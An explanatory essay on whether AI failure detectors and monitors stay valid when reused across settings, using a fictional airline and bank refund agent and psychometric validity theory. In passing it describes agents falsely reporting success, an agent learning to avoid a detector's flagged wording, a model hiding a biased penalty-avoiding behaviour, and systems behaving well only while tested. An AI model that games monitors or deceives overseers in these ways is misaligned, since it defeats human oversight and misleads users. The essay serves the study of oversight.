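# Validity of AI failure detectors reused in new settings

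## What failure detectors are and how they come to be reused

A failure detector is an automated procedure that scores an AI system's output, actions or internal states and flags suspected failures. Most of the AI systems discussed here run on large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to continue a given text. Many are now agents, meaning that the model calls tools, such as a search function or a payments system, between messages to a user and acts on the results. Agents can fail in ways that ordinary software monitoring misses. For example, an agent may stop halfway through a task, raise no error and end with a fluent, confident message. Operators can't read every conversation, so they use detectors to pick out the suspicious ones.

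Failure detectors look for failures such as false claims of success, hallucinations (things the model makes up), lies and unsafe actions. A team builds and tests a detector in one setting (the source setting), meaning a particular model, task, set of tools, group of users, language and way of logging. Another team with a different product then reuses the detector in its own setting (the target setting) instead of building a new one. The question of validity is whether the detector's score still measures the intended failure in the target setting.

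In a hypothetical case, an airline runs a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. The agent sometimes tells a customer that a refund has gone through when the refund database has no record of it. The database updates only overnight, but the airline wants to detect these errors while the customer is still in the chat. Its engineers label several thousand old conversations by checking them against the database, then train a small text classifier that uses only the transcript. The classifier works well enough, and a bank now wants to use it for its own agent, which handles fee reversals and disputed card payments.

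The airline and the bank are fictional, but this kind of failure does occur. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that announced a $686 refund while the database had no record of it.

### Five kinds of detector

The simplest detectors are fixed rules and checks against a database. For example, a rule might flag a conversation if the agent claims to have issued a refund but the refund table has no entry for that order. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated refund desk with a checker of eight such rules, including rules on the order of steps and the amount refunded. He then planted six types of fault in correct runs, 50 of each. The checker caught every fault of four types and none of the other two, with no false alarms on 100 clean runs. One of the missed types was an invented promise added to the reply, which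 none of the eight rules checked. Rules cover only what their author wrote down. This limits what they catch, but it also lets a bank's engineer read the airline's rules and see which lines no longer apply.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to decide whether another model's output or action is a failure. A written instruction defines failure, so people can change what the judge detects by editing that text. The evidence the judge receives matters as much as the instruction. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, asked six judges to check each step of agents' runs in a test health-record system. The judges flagged 54% of the correct runs when they saw only the task and the final answer, but 7% when they also saw the agent's tool calls and the record system's responses. A judge reused on a product that logs less is therefore in effect a different detector,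 even if the model and instruction stay the same.

Trained text classifiers, like the airline's, learn from labelled examples. The simplest one in Advani's study counts short sequences of words, gives less weight to those that are common across transcripts, and adds up a learned weight for each. Such a classifier learns whatever wording separates the two groups of transcripts in its training data, without being given a definition of a false refund claim. Advani timed one at about a millisecond per conversation, compared with about four seconds for a call to an LLM judge.

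Probes use a model's internal computations instead of its text. As a language model processes each token (a word or piece of a word), it computes long lists of numbers known as activations, and a probe is a small classifier trained on them. A linear probe multiplies each number in a list by a learned weight, sums the products, and averages the sums over the tokens. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Such requests are misuse by a user rather than a failure of the model, but the probes work the same way. Probes are appealing because the model produces the activations anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe's own arithmetic. However, a probe is tied to the model it was trained on. Llama-8B has activations 4,096 numbers long and Qwen-7B has 3,584, so a linear probe fitted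 to one cannot run on the other. Reusing a probe therefore usually means applying it to a new task on the same model.

The remaining kind needs no examples of failure at all. It learns what normal behaviour looks like from logs of healthy runs and flags departures. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, record an agent's activations $h_t$ at each step $t$, just before it acts. From successful runs alone they compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each of the $d$ activation values. The score of a new step is its distance from that mean:

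$$z_t = \frac{\lVert (h_t-\mu)/\sigma \rVert_2}{\sqrt{d}}$$

A run's score is that of its least normal step. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) applies the same idea where the operator has no access to activations. Its monitor predicts each step's logged features (the output text, the model's uncertainty, the tool it called) and accumulates the prediction errors. Both monitors measure only how unusual the agent's behavior is. Treating unusual behavior as failure requires a further inference, and an agent that does something new and correct will also look unusual.

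These kinds of detector overlap. Naagarajan and Streif's monitor reads activations, as a probe does, but learns without failure labels. Kramár and colleagues combine two kinds in a cascade, where a probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, less than a tenth of the traffic, to an LLM judge.

### From case to alarm

All kinds of detector turn a conversation into an alarm in much the same way. The operator first decides what counts as one case: a whole conversation, a single step or a single claim. The detector then computes a score from the case's log, say 0.87 for one of the airline's conversations. If the score is above the threshold the operator has set, say 0.80, the detector flags the case. A supervisor then gets a message, or the system holds the agent's reply.

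Some detectors shorten this process. A database check has only two possible scores, so the operator doesn't have to choose a threshold. LLM judges tend to return a verdict and a confidence, which the operator has to convert into a score. In Advani's scheme, a verdict of "completed" with confidence 0.9 becomes a false-success score of 0.1.

There are several ways to set the threshold. Kramár and colleagues choose the one that minimises a weighted sum of misses and false alarms on a separate set of labelled prompts. Naagarajan and Streif have no labelled failures, so they set it so that the detector would flag 10% of known good runs. Both methods use data from a particular setting, and the threshold stays the same when the detector is reused elsewhere unless someone resets it.

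### Measuring a detector on 1,000 cases

Suppose the airline tests its classifier on 1,000 new conversations. Once the database has updated, the airline uses it to label each conversation as a failure or not. These are the reference labels, and the airline scores the classifier against them.

| | False refund claim | No false claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
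| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are failures, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of failures that the detector flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-failures that it does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. The remaining 10% is the false-alarm rate. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are failures, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. About 70% of alarms are therefore false, even with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Mohammadi notes that precision depends on the share of faults in the test set, while sensitivity and specificity do not.

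All of these figures except the base rate depend on the threshold. If the airline raises it, the classifier might flag only 30 of the failures and 19 of the other conversations. Sensitivity would then fall to 60%, and precision would double to 61%.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random failure scores higher than a random non-failure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The airline's test contains 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs of one failure and one non-failure. If the failure has the higher score in 43,700 of them, the AUROC is 0.92, wherever the airline puts the threshold. For comparison, Advani's classifiers reached about 0.83 on customer-service tasks absent from their training data, and none of the LLM judges he tried on that benchmark got above 0.65. A high AUROC means that the detector ranks cases well, but the operator can't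 use it alone to choose a threshold or work out how many alarms will be false.

### What changes between settings

The bank's project looks like the airline's from a distance. Up close, in the invented example, nearly everything the classifier depends on is different.

| | Airline (source setting) | Bank (target setting) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | the model it has run for a year | a newer model from another developer |
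| Task | refund a cancelled ticket | reverse a fee, return a disputed payment |
| Tools | one call issues the refund | a call files a request, and a second system approves it later |
| Users | travellers, mostly one-off | account holders, some of them reporting fraud |
| Language | English | English and Spanish |
| Logging | full transcripts | transcripts with names and amounts masked |

The difference in the tools row can affect which claims count as false. At the bank, an agent may say "your refund is on its way" when the request is filed but nobody has approved it, and it is unclear whether that is a false claim. The airline never had to decide this, because its refunds went through at once or not at all.

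Differences in logging can make it impossible to reuse a detector. Advani built one detector on the wording of customer-service conversations and another on sequences of tool calls by coding agents, and neither can run on the other's data. Other differences are subtler. Dubey's monitors need healthy runs from the exact conditions of use, including the same available tools, typical response times and temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. If any of these changed, the monitors would still run and would not produce an error message.

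### Four uses of one score

The most familiar use of a failure detector is to flag a single conversation that looks wrong so that somebody can check it. Its usefulness depends on how many failures it catches and how much of the reviewers' time it wastes. When Advani had his classifier flag the top-scoring 10% of conversations, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were false alarms. He recommends using it to sort cases before human review and advises against letting it act alone.

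A second use of failure detectors is to count how often failures occur. OpenAI describes a method that replays recent conversations with a model it has not yet released, estimates how often undesired behaviour will occur, and then measures the rate on real traffic after release. The output is a rate, and nobody acts on any single conversation. A count can be wrong even when the alarms are useful. If the airline reported its 135 flags as 135 false refund claims, it would overstate the number nearly threefold.

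Comparisons use counts from two models, two products or two months. OpenAI used a judge built on GPT-5 Thinking to grade replies from five of its models in 19 categories of misbehaviour, and compared the rates on a public collection of chats with the rates in its own production traffic. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* applies a judge for "overselling success" to 8,600 transcripts, some from a public dataset and some from internal use. A detector that is somewhat wrong can still support a comparison if it is equally wrong on both sides. If the bank's flag rate is half the airline's, either the bank's agent is more honest or the classifier is missing more there.

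The last use is as a training signal, where the developer trains the model using the detector's score as a reward or penalty. Ghafouri cites Doctor-R1, a clinical agent whose training reward comes from an LLM judge that scores each turn, partly on safety. This use is the most demanding for a detector because training favours whatever raises the score. If the airline penalised its next agent for every flagged conversation, the agent could improve its score by avoiding the phrases the classifier has learned to flag, while refunds still went missing.

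### Why reuse is attractive

Labels take a lot of work to produce. *Should I build automated evaluators for every failure mode I find?* (hamel.dev, 2025) estimates that an LLM judge needs more than 100 labelled examples, weekly maintenance, and coordination between developers, product managers and subject experts. Simple code checks take far less work, but they cannot capture subjective qualities. Naagarajan and Streif observe that a monitor in live use typically has no labels.

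This is worse when failures are rare. If one bank conversation in 200 contains a false refund claim, the bank has to label about 10,000 conversations to collect 50 examples, which takes 500 hours at three minutes each. Dubey had this problem in a study of fabricated figures. He had committed in advance to a minimum of 10 cases but got only 2 in 55 runs, so he made no claim about detection. Some failures that developers track are orders of magnitude rarer. In OpenAI's sample of roughly 100,000 conversations, a behaviour had to occur in about 0.003% of conversations to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

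General-purpose detectors are also available ready-made. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building and testing agents, includes a function called `detect_failures`. It passes the log of an agent's session to an LLM (a Claude Sonnet model by default), which checks each step against a list of more than 20 kinds of failure, including timeouts and fabricated tool outputs. For each suspected failure, the function returns the step, the category, evidence such as a quotation, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Users can set the confidence threshold to 0.5 (the default), 0.75 or 0.9.

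The package installs with one command, and Strands Agents' *Detectors* lists monitoring production agents among its uses. Chen, in *AI Agent Failure Detection and Root Cause Analysis with Strands Evals*, shows how to run the diagnosis automatically on every test. The documentation describes the 0.9 setting as high-precision. But 0.9 is the judge's own stated confidence, and the three cut-offs are the same for an airline, a bank and a hospital. The bank would need labelled conversations of its own, an expense it was hoping to avoid, to learn what share of the flags at that setting are real failures.

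## What validity means and what the case for reuse assumes

Before labelling conversations, the bank has to decide what counts as a false refund claim. The construct is the failure people intend to measure, as they would define it before any detector or label existed. For the airline, it is an agent telling a customer that a refund has gone through when it hasn't. The written definition turns the construct into a rule a labeller can apply, such as "the agent states that a refund is complete, and the refund table has no entry for the order". Applying the rule to a conversation gives the reference label, which the airline compares with the classifier's score.

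The construct, the rule, the label and the score can conflict. Suppose the agent tells a customer at noon that her $120 refund is done, although the call to the refund tool failed. A clerk notices the failed call at four o'clock and issues the refund by hand. The next morning the engineers find an entry in the table, so they label the conversation sound. The classifier had scored it 0.87 and flagged it. The airline's test counts this correct flag as a false alarm because the label is wrong. The written definition caused the error, because it doesn't specify when the entry has to exist.

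Psychologists have the same problem when they test people. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) imagine researchers who check whether counting the dots in a test figure indicates "compulsive rigidity" by using a psychiatrist's ratings as the standard. One patient never counts dots, but the psychiatrist rates him as rigid, partly because he straightened a crooked desk blotter. Cronbach and Meehl see no reason to think that straightening blotters is a better sign of rigidity than counting dots.

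People can also disagree about the construct. A compliance officer might count the bank's "your refund is on its way" as false until somebody approves the refund, while a product manager might not. The same test results may then convince one of them that the detector works and the other that it doesn't.

### Validity, accuracy and reliability

Validity is how well the evidence supports reading a detector's score as a measure of the construct for a stated use. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the detector's verdict matches the reference label. The airline's classifier matched it in 895 of 1,000 cases. Reliability is how closely repeated measurements of the same case agree, whether or not they are correct. A detector can have any one of these properties without the other two.

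A rule that flags every even order number is perfectly reliable, because it gives the same verdict each time, but it is right only about half the time and measures nothing. Accuracy without reliability is just as easy to get when failures are rare. At the airline's base rate of 5%, a program that flags 1% of conversations at random is right in about 94% of cases, because nearly all conversations are sound and it flags very few of them. If the airline runs the program twice, the two runs will flag almost entirely different conversations.

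An LLM judge may be valid but unreliable if it sees the agent's tool calls but runs at such a high temperature that its verdict is partly luck. Such a judge might flag 60% of false refund claims and 30% of sound conversations, with nothing else affecting the chance of a flag. It would be right in only 69.5% of cases, and two runs would disagree about a sound conversation 42% of the time. But over twenty runs it would flag a false claim about 12 times and a sound conversation about 6 times, so its verdicts do carry information about the failure. Whether this judge counts as valid depends on the theory of validity.

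### Evidence from many predictions

In the early 1950s a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what research a test needs before publication. The usual method was to give people the test, obtain an independent criterion for the same people and compute the correlation between the two. The airline's test on 1,000 conversations follows this pattern, with the database lookup as the criterion and the classifier as a faster substitute. Cronbach and Meehl, who both sat on the committee, argued that researchers need further work, which they called construct validation, when no available criterion fully defines the quality they want to measure.

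Cronbach and Meehl's main example is a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed an exam. Predicting sweating requires only the correlation and the conditions of the study. But if somebody claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, they have to consider rival explanations. The test might measure academic ambition, in which case a threat to the students' money should give different results. Cronbach and Meehl suppose that the test also correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim, so ambition now looks like a poor explanation. They call the system of expected relations around a construct its nomological network. Varied predictions are stronger evidence than similar ones, because a rival explanation is unlikely to account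 for them all.

For the refund detector, Cronbach and Meehl would ask for a list of predictions about how its score should behave. If engineers make the refund tool fail silently in a test copy of the system, the average score should go up. Customers in high-scoring conversations should write back more often to ask where their money is. The score shouldn't depend on how chatty the customer was. If the score stays flat when the tool breaks, the classifier may be at fault, or the agent may have noticed the error and told the customer, leaving no extra false claims to detect. Cronbach and Meehl warn that when a prediction fails, any of the assumptions behind it may be wrong, including the theory of how the agent's failure comes about.

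They also show how to put rough limits on the problem. Suppose a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity is defined as unrelated to knowledge. Then at least 0.40² = 16% of the variation in scores, leaving out random noise, is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, a tentative lower limit for the relevant share is 0.60² = 36%. The relevant share would then lie between 36% and 84%. The airline could apply the same method to conversation length, but only if longer conversations don't contain more false claims.

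### What scores mean and what people do with them

*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) defines validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on scores. On this view, validity is a property of the interpretation of a score, because the score depends on the context and the respondent as well as the test. Whether an interpretation holds in another setting is always an empirical question. Messick applies "score" to objects and institutions as well as people, so the theory extends fairly easily to software. He also insisted in an earlier report, *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990), that validity is a matter of degree.

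Messick describes two threats to validity. A test can leave out part of the construct, as the airline's classifier would if it caught false claims about cash refunds but missed those about vouchers. A test can also measure something irrelevant. In his example, a test of subject knowledge is so hard to read that poor readers get low scores however much they know. What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct. An agent's overconfident tone should not affect scores on a measure of false refund claims, but it might be part of what a measure of "misleading the customer" should capture.

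Messick also includes consequences in validity, which is the most disputed part of his theory. Suppose the airline holds back replies in flagged conversations, and customers with poor English wait longer as a result. Messick would ask why. If the agent really does make more false claims to those customers, the detector is working correctly and the airline has to fix its agent. If the detector is reacting to their English instead, the delay is evidence against its validity.

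All this leaves an engineer with a long list of possible studies. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, complained that the literature explained how to collect each kind of evidence but gave little help in choosing among them. He proposes first writing out the interpretive argument, the chain of inferences and assumptions that leads from a score to a conclusion or decision. The researcher then evaluates that chain in a validity argument, concentrating on its most doubtful assumptions.

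For the airline, the chain might run from a score of 0.87 to "this conversation probably contains a false refund claim", and then to "hold the reply". The last step assumes that a delay harms the customer less than a false claim would, which testing the classifier can't establish. Kane later made the general point that validating an interpretation of a score does not validate a use that rests on it, and that more ambitious claims need more support. Cizek (2015), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, goes further and argues that using the word "validity" for both interpretation and use has harmed the field.

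An argument can also omit an assumption that matters. Kane examined seven assumptions behind using a test to place students in remedial algebra or calculus. Messick noted that Kane had not examined whether a total score was the right way to combine the answers, since strength in some algebra skills can hide weakness in others. The airline's classifier adds up word weights, so a lot of careful, polite wording could cancel out one false sentence in the same way.

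### A cause behind the score

*The concept of validity*, by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, gives a much simpler account. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. Evidence helps people find out whether a test is valid, but the test's validity does not depend on that evidence.

*The end of construct validity* defends the same position with the example of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed escaped from burning materials. If validity is the strength of the evidence for an interpretation, then phlogiston measures "were valid" in the 17th century and "became invalid" when the theory collapsed. The paper treats this as absurd, and it is an awkward result, since phlogiston never existed. A follower of Messick could reply that the chemists' interpretation was justified but mistaken. That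 reply makes "valid" mean something like "justified", but according to Larroulet Philippi (2020), most practitioners want to know whether an instrument measures the thing in question. He finds no settled consensus on how to make that idea precise.

Newton points out in *The importance of ideas* that a test can be valid on the causal account and still be useless for measuring, because noise and interference may also affect its scores. He adds that Borsboom and his co-authors are happy with this conclusion. They could therefore call the high-temperature judge valid, while Messick and Kane would first ask how the airline wanted to use the judge's verdicts.

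The causal account helps most in working out what a detector could be reacting to. The airline's classifier reads only the transcript, which contains the agent's claim but not the missing refund. The missing refund can affect the score only if it leaves some trace in the conversation, for example if the agent's wording becomes vaguer after a failed call. If the agent writes the same sentence whether or not the call succeeded, the classifier can find refund claims but can't separate true ones from false ones. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) uses the term "structural" for cases in which no function of the available signals can separate failure from normal operation. More training data won't help in these cases, and the operator needs a different kind of evidence, such as the tool's response.

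The bank's refunds add a timing problem because a second system approves them later, perhaps after the chat has ended. If that system wrongly drops a request, the classifier has already produced its score, so the error can't have affected it. The classifier might still predict dropped requests if something earlier in the conversation makes them more likely, but the bank would have to test those predictions as forecasts.

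The two camps disagree about what "validity" means but give the bank similar practical advice. Messick and Kane would say the bank's interpretation of the score needs its own support. Borsboom and his co-authors would ask whether failure has any causal effect on the score in the bank's system.

### How AI researchers use these ideas

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, trace the use of construct validity in machine learning through studies of fairness, critiques of benchmarks and recent position papers that treat evaluating generative AI as a social-science measurement problem. One idea they take from this work is measurement modelling, in which researchers treat the link between something observable, such as a count of flags, and something unobservable, such as safety, as an assumption they have to validate.

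Lin and colleagues use automated driving as their example. California required companies testing automated cars on public roads to report their mileage and their disengagements, the occasions when the automation stopped driving and a human took over. The state's motor vehicle department describes the reports as records of each company's own activity, but readers may be tempted to use them to rank companies. Lin and colleagues identify four ways such data can fail to support a claim that one system is safer: the recorded event may not represent safety, and the companies may have had unequal opportunities to record events, driven under different conditions, or logged events differently. A study of 7.14 million Waymo miles without a human driver corrected for unequal opportunity by relating crashes to distance, but its conclusion still depended on how the researchers constructed the benchmark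 for human drivers.

The same mismatches could arise if the bank compared its monthly flags with the airline's. Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract" that states the capability, outcome, opportunity, conditions, data collection and comparator before anyone compares results. They base their argument on the driving case and don't present the contract as a new metric or statistical method.

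Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, studies agents that propose changes to their own prompts, tools or memory. An automatic evaluator scores each change. Lonkar requires a new comparison between the evaluator and a reference procedure every time, because an update can change the agent's style and therefore how well the evaluator agrees with the reference. The same reasoning applies to a detector whose operator switches to a new model. Lonkar concedes that if the reference procedure is systematically wrong, the method's statistical guarantees hold only relative to it. He tested the method in a simulation, not on a real agent.

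### Is held-out testing enough?

An engineer might say that this vocabulary adds little to ordinary held-out testing, which means testing a detector on labelled cases that were not used to train it. On this view, good results on those cases are all the bank needs before using the detector. Psychologists made the same objection in the 1950s. Cronbach and Meehl quote Anastasi, who called it "pure speculation" to claim that a test measures anything beyond its criterion. Spiker and McCandless wanted to replace validation with a list of how well each test predicts other observed variables.

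The objection is right about a narrow claim. If the bank labels a random sample of its own conversations well and wants to know how often the classifier will agree with such labels on next week's conversations, a held-out test is enough. Theory can even do harm. Cronbach and Meehl complain about test authors who presented elaborate rationalisations as validation.

However, a held-out test is not enough to justify reuse. Held-out conversations from the airline share the airline's peculiarities, so a classifier that learned one of those peculiarities will pass. Testing this way also means assuming that the labels are correct, including the label on the $120 refund that a clerk issued at four o'clock. And the bank wants to use the classifier in untested conditions. Cronbach and Meehl made a similar point about counsellors, who have to forecast behaviour in situations for which no correlation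 is available and so must rely on a general idea of what the test measures. Ideas about validity are therefore useful for choosing which cases to put in the test, and the engineer's complaint is fair if they don't change that choice.

### The argument for reuse

In Kane's terms, a team that carries a detector over to a new setting relies on an interpretive argument, usually without writing it down. It has five premises:

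1. The test cases labelled as failures are real instances of the failure.
2. The score responds to the failure and not to a confounder, which is any other property that varied together with the failure in the test data.
3. The score separates this failure from similar ones.
4. The link between score and failure holds in the target setting.
5. The threshold and error rates hold closely enough for the intended use.

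Therefore, an alarm means the same in the target setting as it did in the source setting.

Suppose the bank installs the airline's classifier and gets an alarm. The table shows how each premise could fail, and what the alarm might then mean.

| What fails | What happened | What the alarm might mean at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| The labelled failures are real | The airline kept vouchers in a separate table, so its engineers labelled every voucher refund as a false claim | The customer received a credit instead of cash |
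| The score responds to the failure | The airline's false claims mostly followed slow tool calls, and the classifier learned the agent's apology for the wait | The system was slow |
| The score separates similar failures | The classifier gives high scores to any wrong statement about a refund | The refund exists, but the agent quoted the wrong amount |
| The link holds in the target setting | The airline's agent gave a reference number only for real refunds, while the bank's agent invents one for false claims and often omits it for real ones | The refund is real and the agent left out the number |
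| The threshold and error rates hold | Sensitivity and specificity stay at 80% and 90%, but only one bank conversation in 200 contains a false claim | A false refund claim, but with a probability of only about 4%, compared with 30% at the airline |

A false premise doesn't make every alarm wrong. If slow calls also lead to false claims at the bank, a classifier that detects apologies will still catch some of those claims, and the bank might confirm this on its own labelled conversations. The confounder still matters because the link between slow calls and false claims can change. Suppose the bank's engineers make the agent check for a completed refund after every slow call. The false claims stop, but the agent still apologises for the wait, so the alarms continue.

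How much this matters depends on what the bank does with the score:

| Use | What has to hold most closely | What the use can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging conversations for review | Real failures behind the labels, and a link between score and failure in the target setting | A confounder that still accompanies the failure, and similar failures that reviewers also want to see |
| Counting failures | All of the above, plus separation from similar failures and known error rates | High error rates, if the bank can estimate them well enough to correct the count |
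| Comparing models, products or months | Real failures behind the labels, separation from similar failures, and a score that no confounder shifts on one side only | Errors that are equally common on both sides, though they can make a difference look smaller |
| Training a model | Real failures behind the labels, a score that responds to the failure itself, and a link that survives training | A badly placed threshold, if the training uses the score directly |

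Training is the hardest use to validate in advance, because the model can learn to avoid whatever the classifier flags. The bank would need the link to hold for replies the model has not yet learned to write, and the bank can't label those replies before training starts.

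## Whether the test cases are real instances of the failure

The first premise of the argument for reuse is that the test cases labelled as failures really are failures. How hard this is to establish depends on what a labeller can compare each case with.

| Failure | What the labeller compares it with | How the label can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| False refund claim | The refund table | Someone adds the entry later, or it sits in another table |
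| Hallucination about the bank's fees | The bank's fee policy | The labeller reads an old version, or takes a loose paraphrase for an invention |
| Unsafe action | A rule, or an expert's view of what could have happened | Experts differ on how much risk is acceptable |
| Lie | What the model believed when it replied | Nobody can look the belief up |

One conversation can belong in more than one row. Suppose the refund tool returns an error and the airline's agent tells the customer that her $120 is back in her account. The airline can confirm from its refund table that the claim is false. To call it a lie, the airline would also have to show that the agent had registered the error and believed there was no refund, since an agent that overlooked the error simply made a mistake. An airline that only wants to catch false claims can ignore this difference, because the customer is missing $120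 either way. But the difference matters to a team reusing someone else's lie detector, because the detector's test results depend on how its developers decided what the model believed.

### People and language models as labellers

Suppose two reviewers at the bank label the same 200 conversations. One marks 20 as containing false claims and the other marks 16, with 10 in common. They agree on 184 of the 200, or 92%, but of the 26 conversations that at least one of them marked, they agree on only 10. As with accuracy, the many sound conversations raise the overall figure.

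The bank should find out why the reviewers disagree on the 16 disputed cases before asking a third reviewer to settle them. If one of them missed a line, more reviewers will help. If they disagree about what counts as false, as the compliance officer and the product manager might, the bank has to clarify the written definition, since a vote would only show which reading is more common among its reviewers.

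An LLM can label far more conversations than people can, but some of its labels are wrong. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether models stay honest under pressure. Each scenario comes with one statement, and the label depends on whether the model's reply contradicts it. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda compared these labels with the judgments of an LLM that read the whole transcript, and found low agreement. In one scenario, the model works for a church with a rodent problem, and the statement is that the staff know about the rodents. The model admits that they do, so the label is "honest". But the model also makes up reassuring details, such as that the rodents stay well away from the sanctuary. The LLM called this a lie, and when Smith and colleagues read such transcripts, they often agreed with the LLM.

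Smith and colleagues point out that using the LLM's verdicts as labels, even if they seem better, would give an LLM judge a score of 100% by definition, so the test would be little use for comparing the judge with a probe. They add that MASK's designers mainly wanted to compare how often different models lie. Label errors do less harm to that comparison, because a difference between two models will probably still show.

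An LLM labeller may also rely on its own knowledge. The research group EleutherAI tested this in 2026. It asked Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, several hundred trivia questions five times each, then kept 60 that Gemma always got right and 60 that it always got wrong. It paired all 120 questions with the same reply, an apology for not knowing the answer. That reply is false where Gemma knows the answer and honest where it doesn't, and the wording gives no clue which. Three LLM judges still told the two apart with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, could answer the question predicted the label even better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. The judges probably used their own knowledge as a guide to Gemma's. A team that labelled its data with such a judge would record honest ignorance as lying wherever the judge knew an answer that the agent didn't.

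A test's answer key can be wrong. Liars' Bench, a dataset by Kretschmar and colleagues (2025), labels replies by several models as "honest" or "lie". In one part of it, a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly when the question is worded ordinarily but incorrectly when the user seems to want the answer for something harmful, and the dataset counts the incorrect answer as a lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, used an LLM that doesn't refuse dangerous questions to check the key for one model's replies. The LLM disagreed with the key in 13% of the cases labelled honest and 34% of those labelled as lies. This checker can also be wrong. In the version of the test that Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) used in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, it called only one label outright incorrect, and Cooney and colleagues thought that label was right.

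Other researchers reuse these labels. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes lie-detection probes trained on Liars' Bench transcripts and tested on other parts of the dataset, including this one. Any errors in the labels would also affect the probes' scores.

### How label errors distort a test score

Suppose 100 of 1,000 conversations contain a real failure, a base rate of 10%. The labeller catches 80% of the failures and wrongly marks 5% of the other conversations as failures.

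| | Labelled failure | Labelled sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No failure | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

A perfect detector flags exactly the 100 real failures. The engineers don't know which cases those are, so they compare its flags with the labels. It flagged 80 of the 125 labelled failures, so they record a sensitivity of 64%. They also count its other 20 flags as false alarms, though each is a real failure that the labeller missed.

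A second detector has learned to copy the labeller's decisions, including the mistakes. It flags all 125 labelled failures and nothing else, so the engineers record a sensitivity and specificity of 100%. But it misses 20 of the 100 real failures, and 45 of its 125 alarms are false. Anyone using these results to choose between the two detectors would pick this one, even though the first is better.

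In general, if $\pi$ is the base rate and the labels have sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$, a perfect detector will appear to have a sensitivity of

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)(1-c)}$$

A perfect detector's apparent sensitivity equals the precision of the labels, so it falls as failures become rarer. If the base rate is 10% at the airline and 1% at the bank, apparent sensitivity drops from 64% to 14%. Engineers testing whether the detector transfers might conclude that it had failed at the bank, even though it is perfect in both places and the labeller is equally careful.

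Label errors can push a score in either direction. A detector with a true sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90%, whose mistakes are independent of the labeller's, would appear to have a sensitivity of about 55% when tested on these labels at the 10% base rate. If the detector shared the labeller's mistakes, its score would rise. That could easily happen if the bank labelled its conversations with an LLM judge, trained a classifier on the verdicts, and used the same judge to label the test set. To find out whether it had, the bank would need better labels for at least a sample, for example from a specialist who checks each claim against the payment records.

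### Why lies are hard to label

For lies there may be no better record to check. Smith and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, argue that this is the main obstacle to progress in detecting deception. Their argument has four steps:

1. To test a deception detector, researchers need cases they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.
2. The most important cases are strategic, meaning that the system is trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something.
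3. Calling a case strategic requires a claim about the system's beliefs and goals.
4. In the existing test sets, a reflex, role-play or a changed belief could often explain the behaviour instead.

They conclude that nobody can yet show that a detector works on strategic deception, even if one of the existing detectors does.

Smith and colleagues chose to measure strategy in particular. They justify this by comparison with flattery, which developers can measure from behaviour and train away. But a system that detects it is being tested might behave well until the test is over.

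Smith and colleagues define belief by its use in prediction: a model believes a statement to the extent that assuming it does helps to predict its behaviour. Researchers can usually guess an animal's goal, such as food, and infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, they are unsure of both the goals and the beliefs. A chat model also takes no actions apart from writing, so if it says one thing and later the opposite, researchers have no other behaviour to show which statement it believes.

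Smith and colleagues want to test detectors on strategic deception, in which the deceiver acts on a guess about what someone else will believe, as a poker player does when bluffing. Some models that researchers have trained to deceive look more like a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play. The dog may have learned that whining gets the door opened, without any idea of what its owner thinks. One such model gives wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice.

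Other cases are less clear. In one experiment, training rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities but penalised it for mentioning nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which avoided the penalty. It might have worked out that it had to hide the bias, or training might have attached harsher words to some nationalities. One way to tell is to change what the target of the suspected deception seems to believe. For example, if a dog keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, the whining is more likely to be a reflex.

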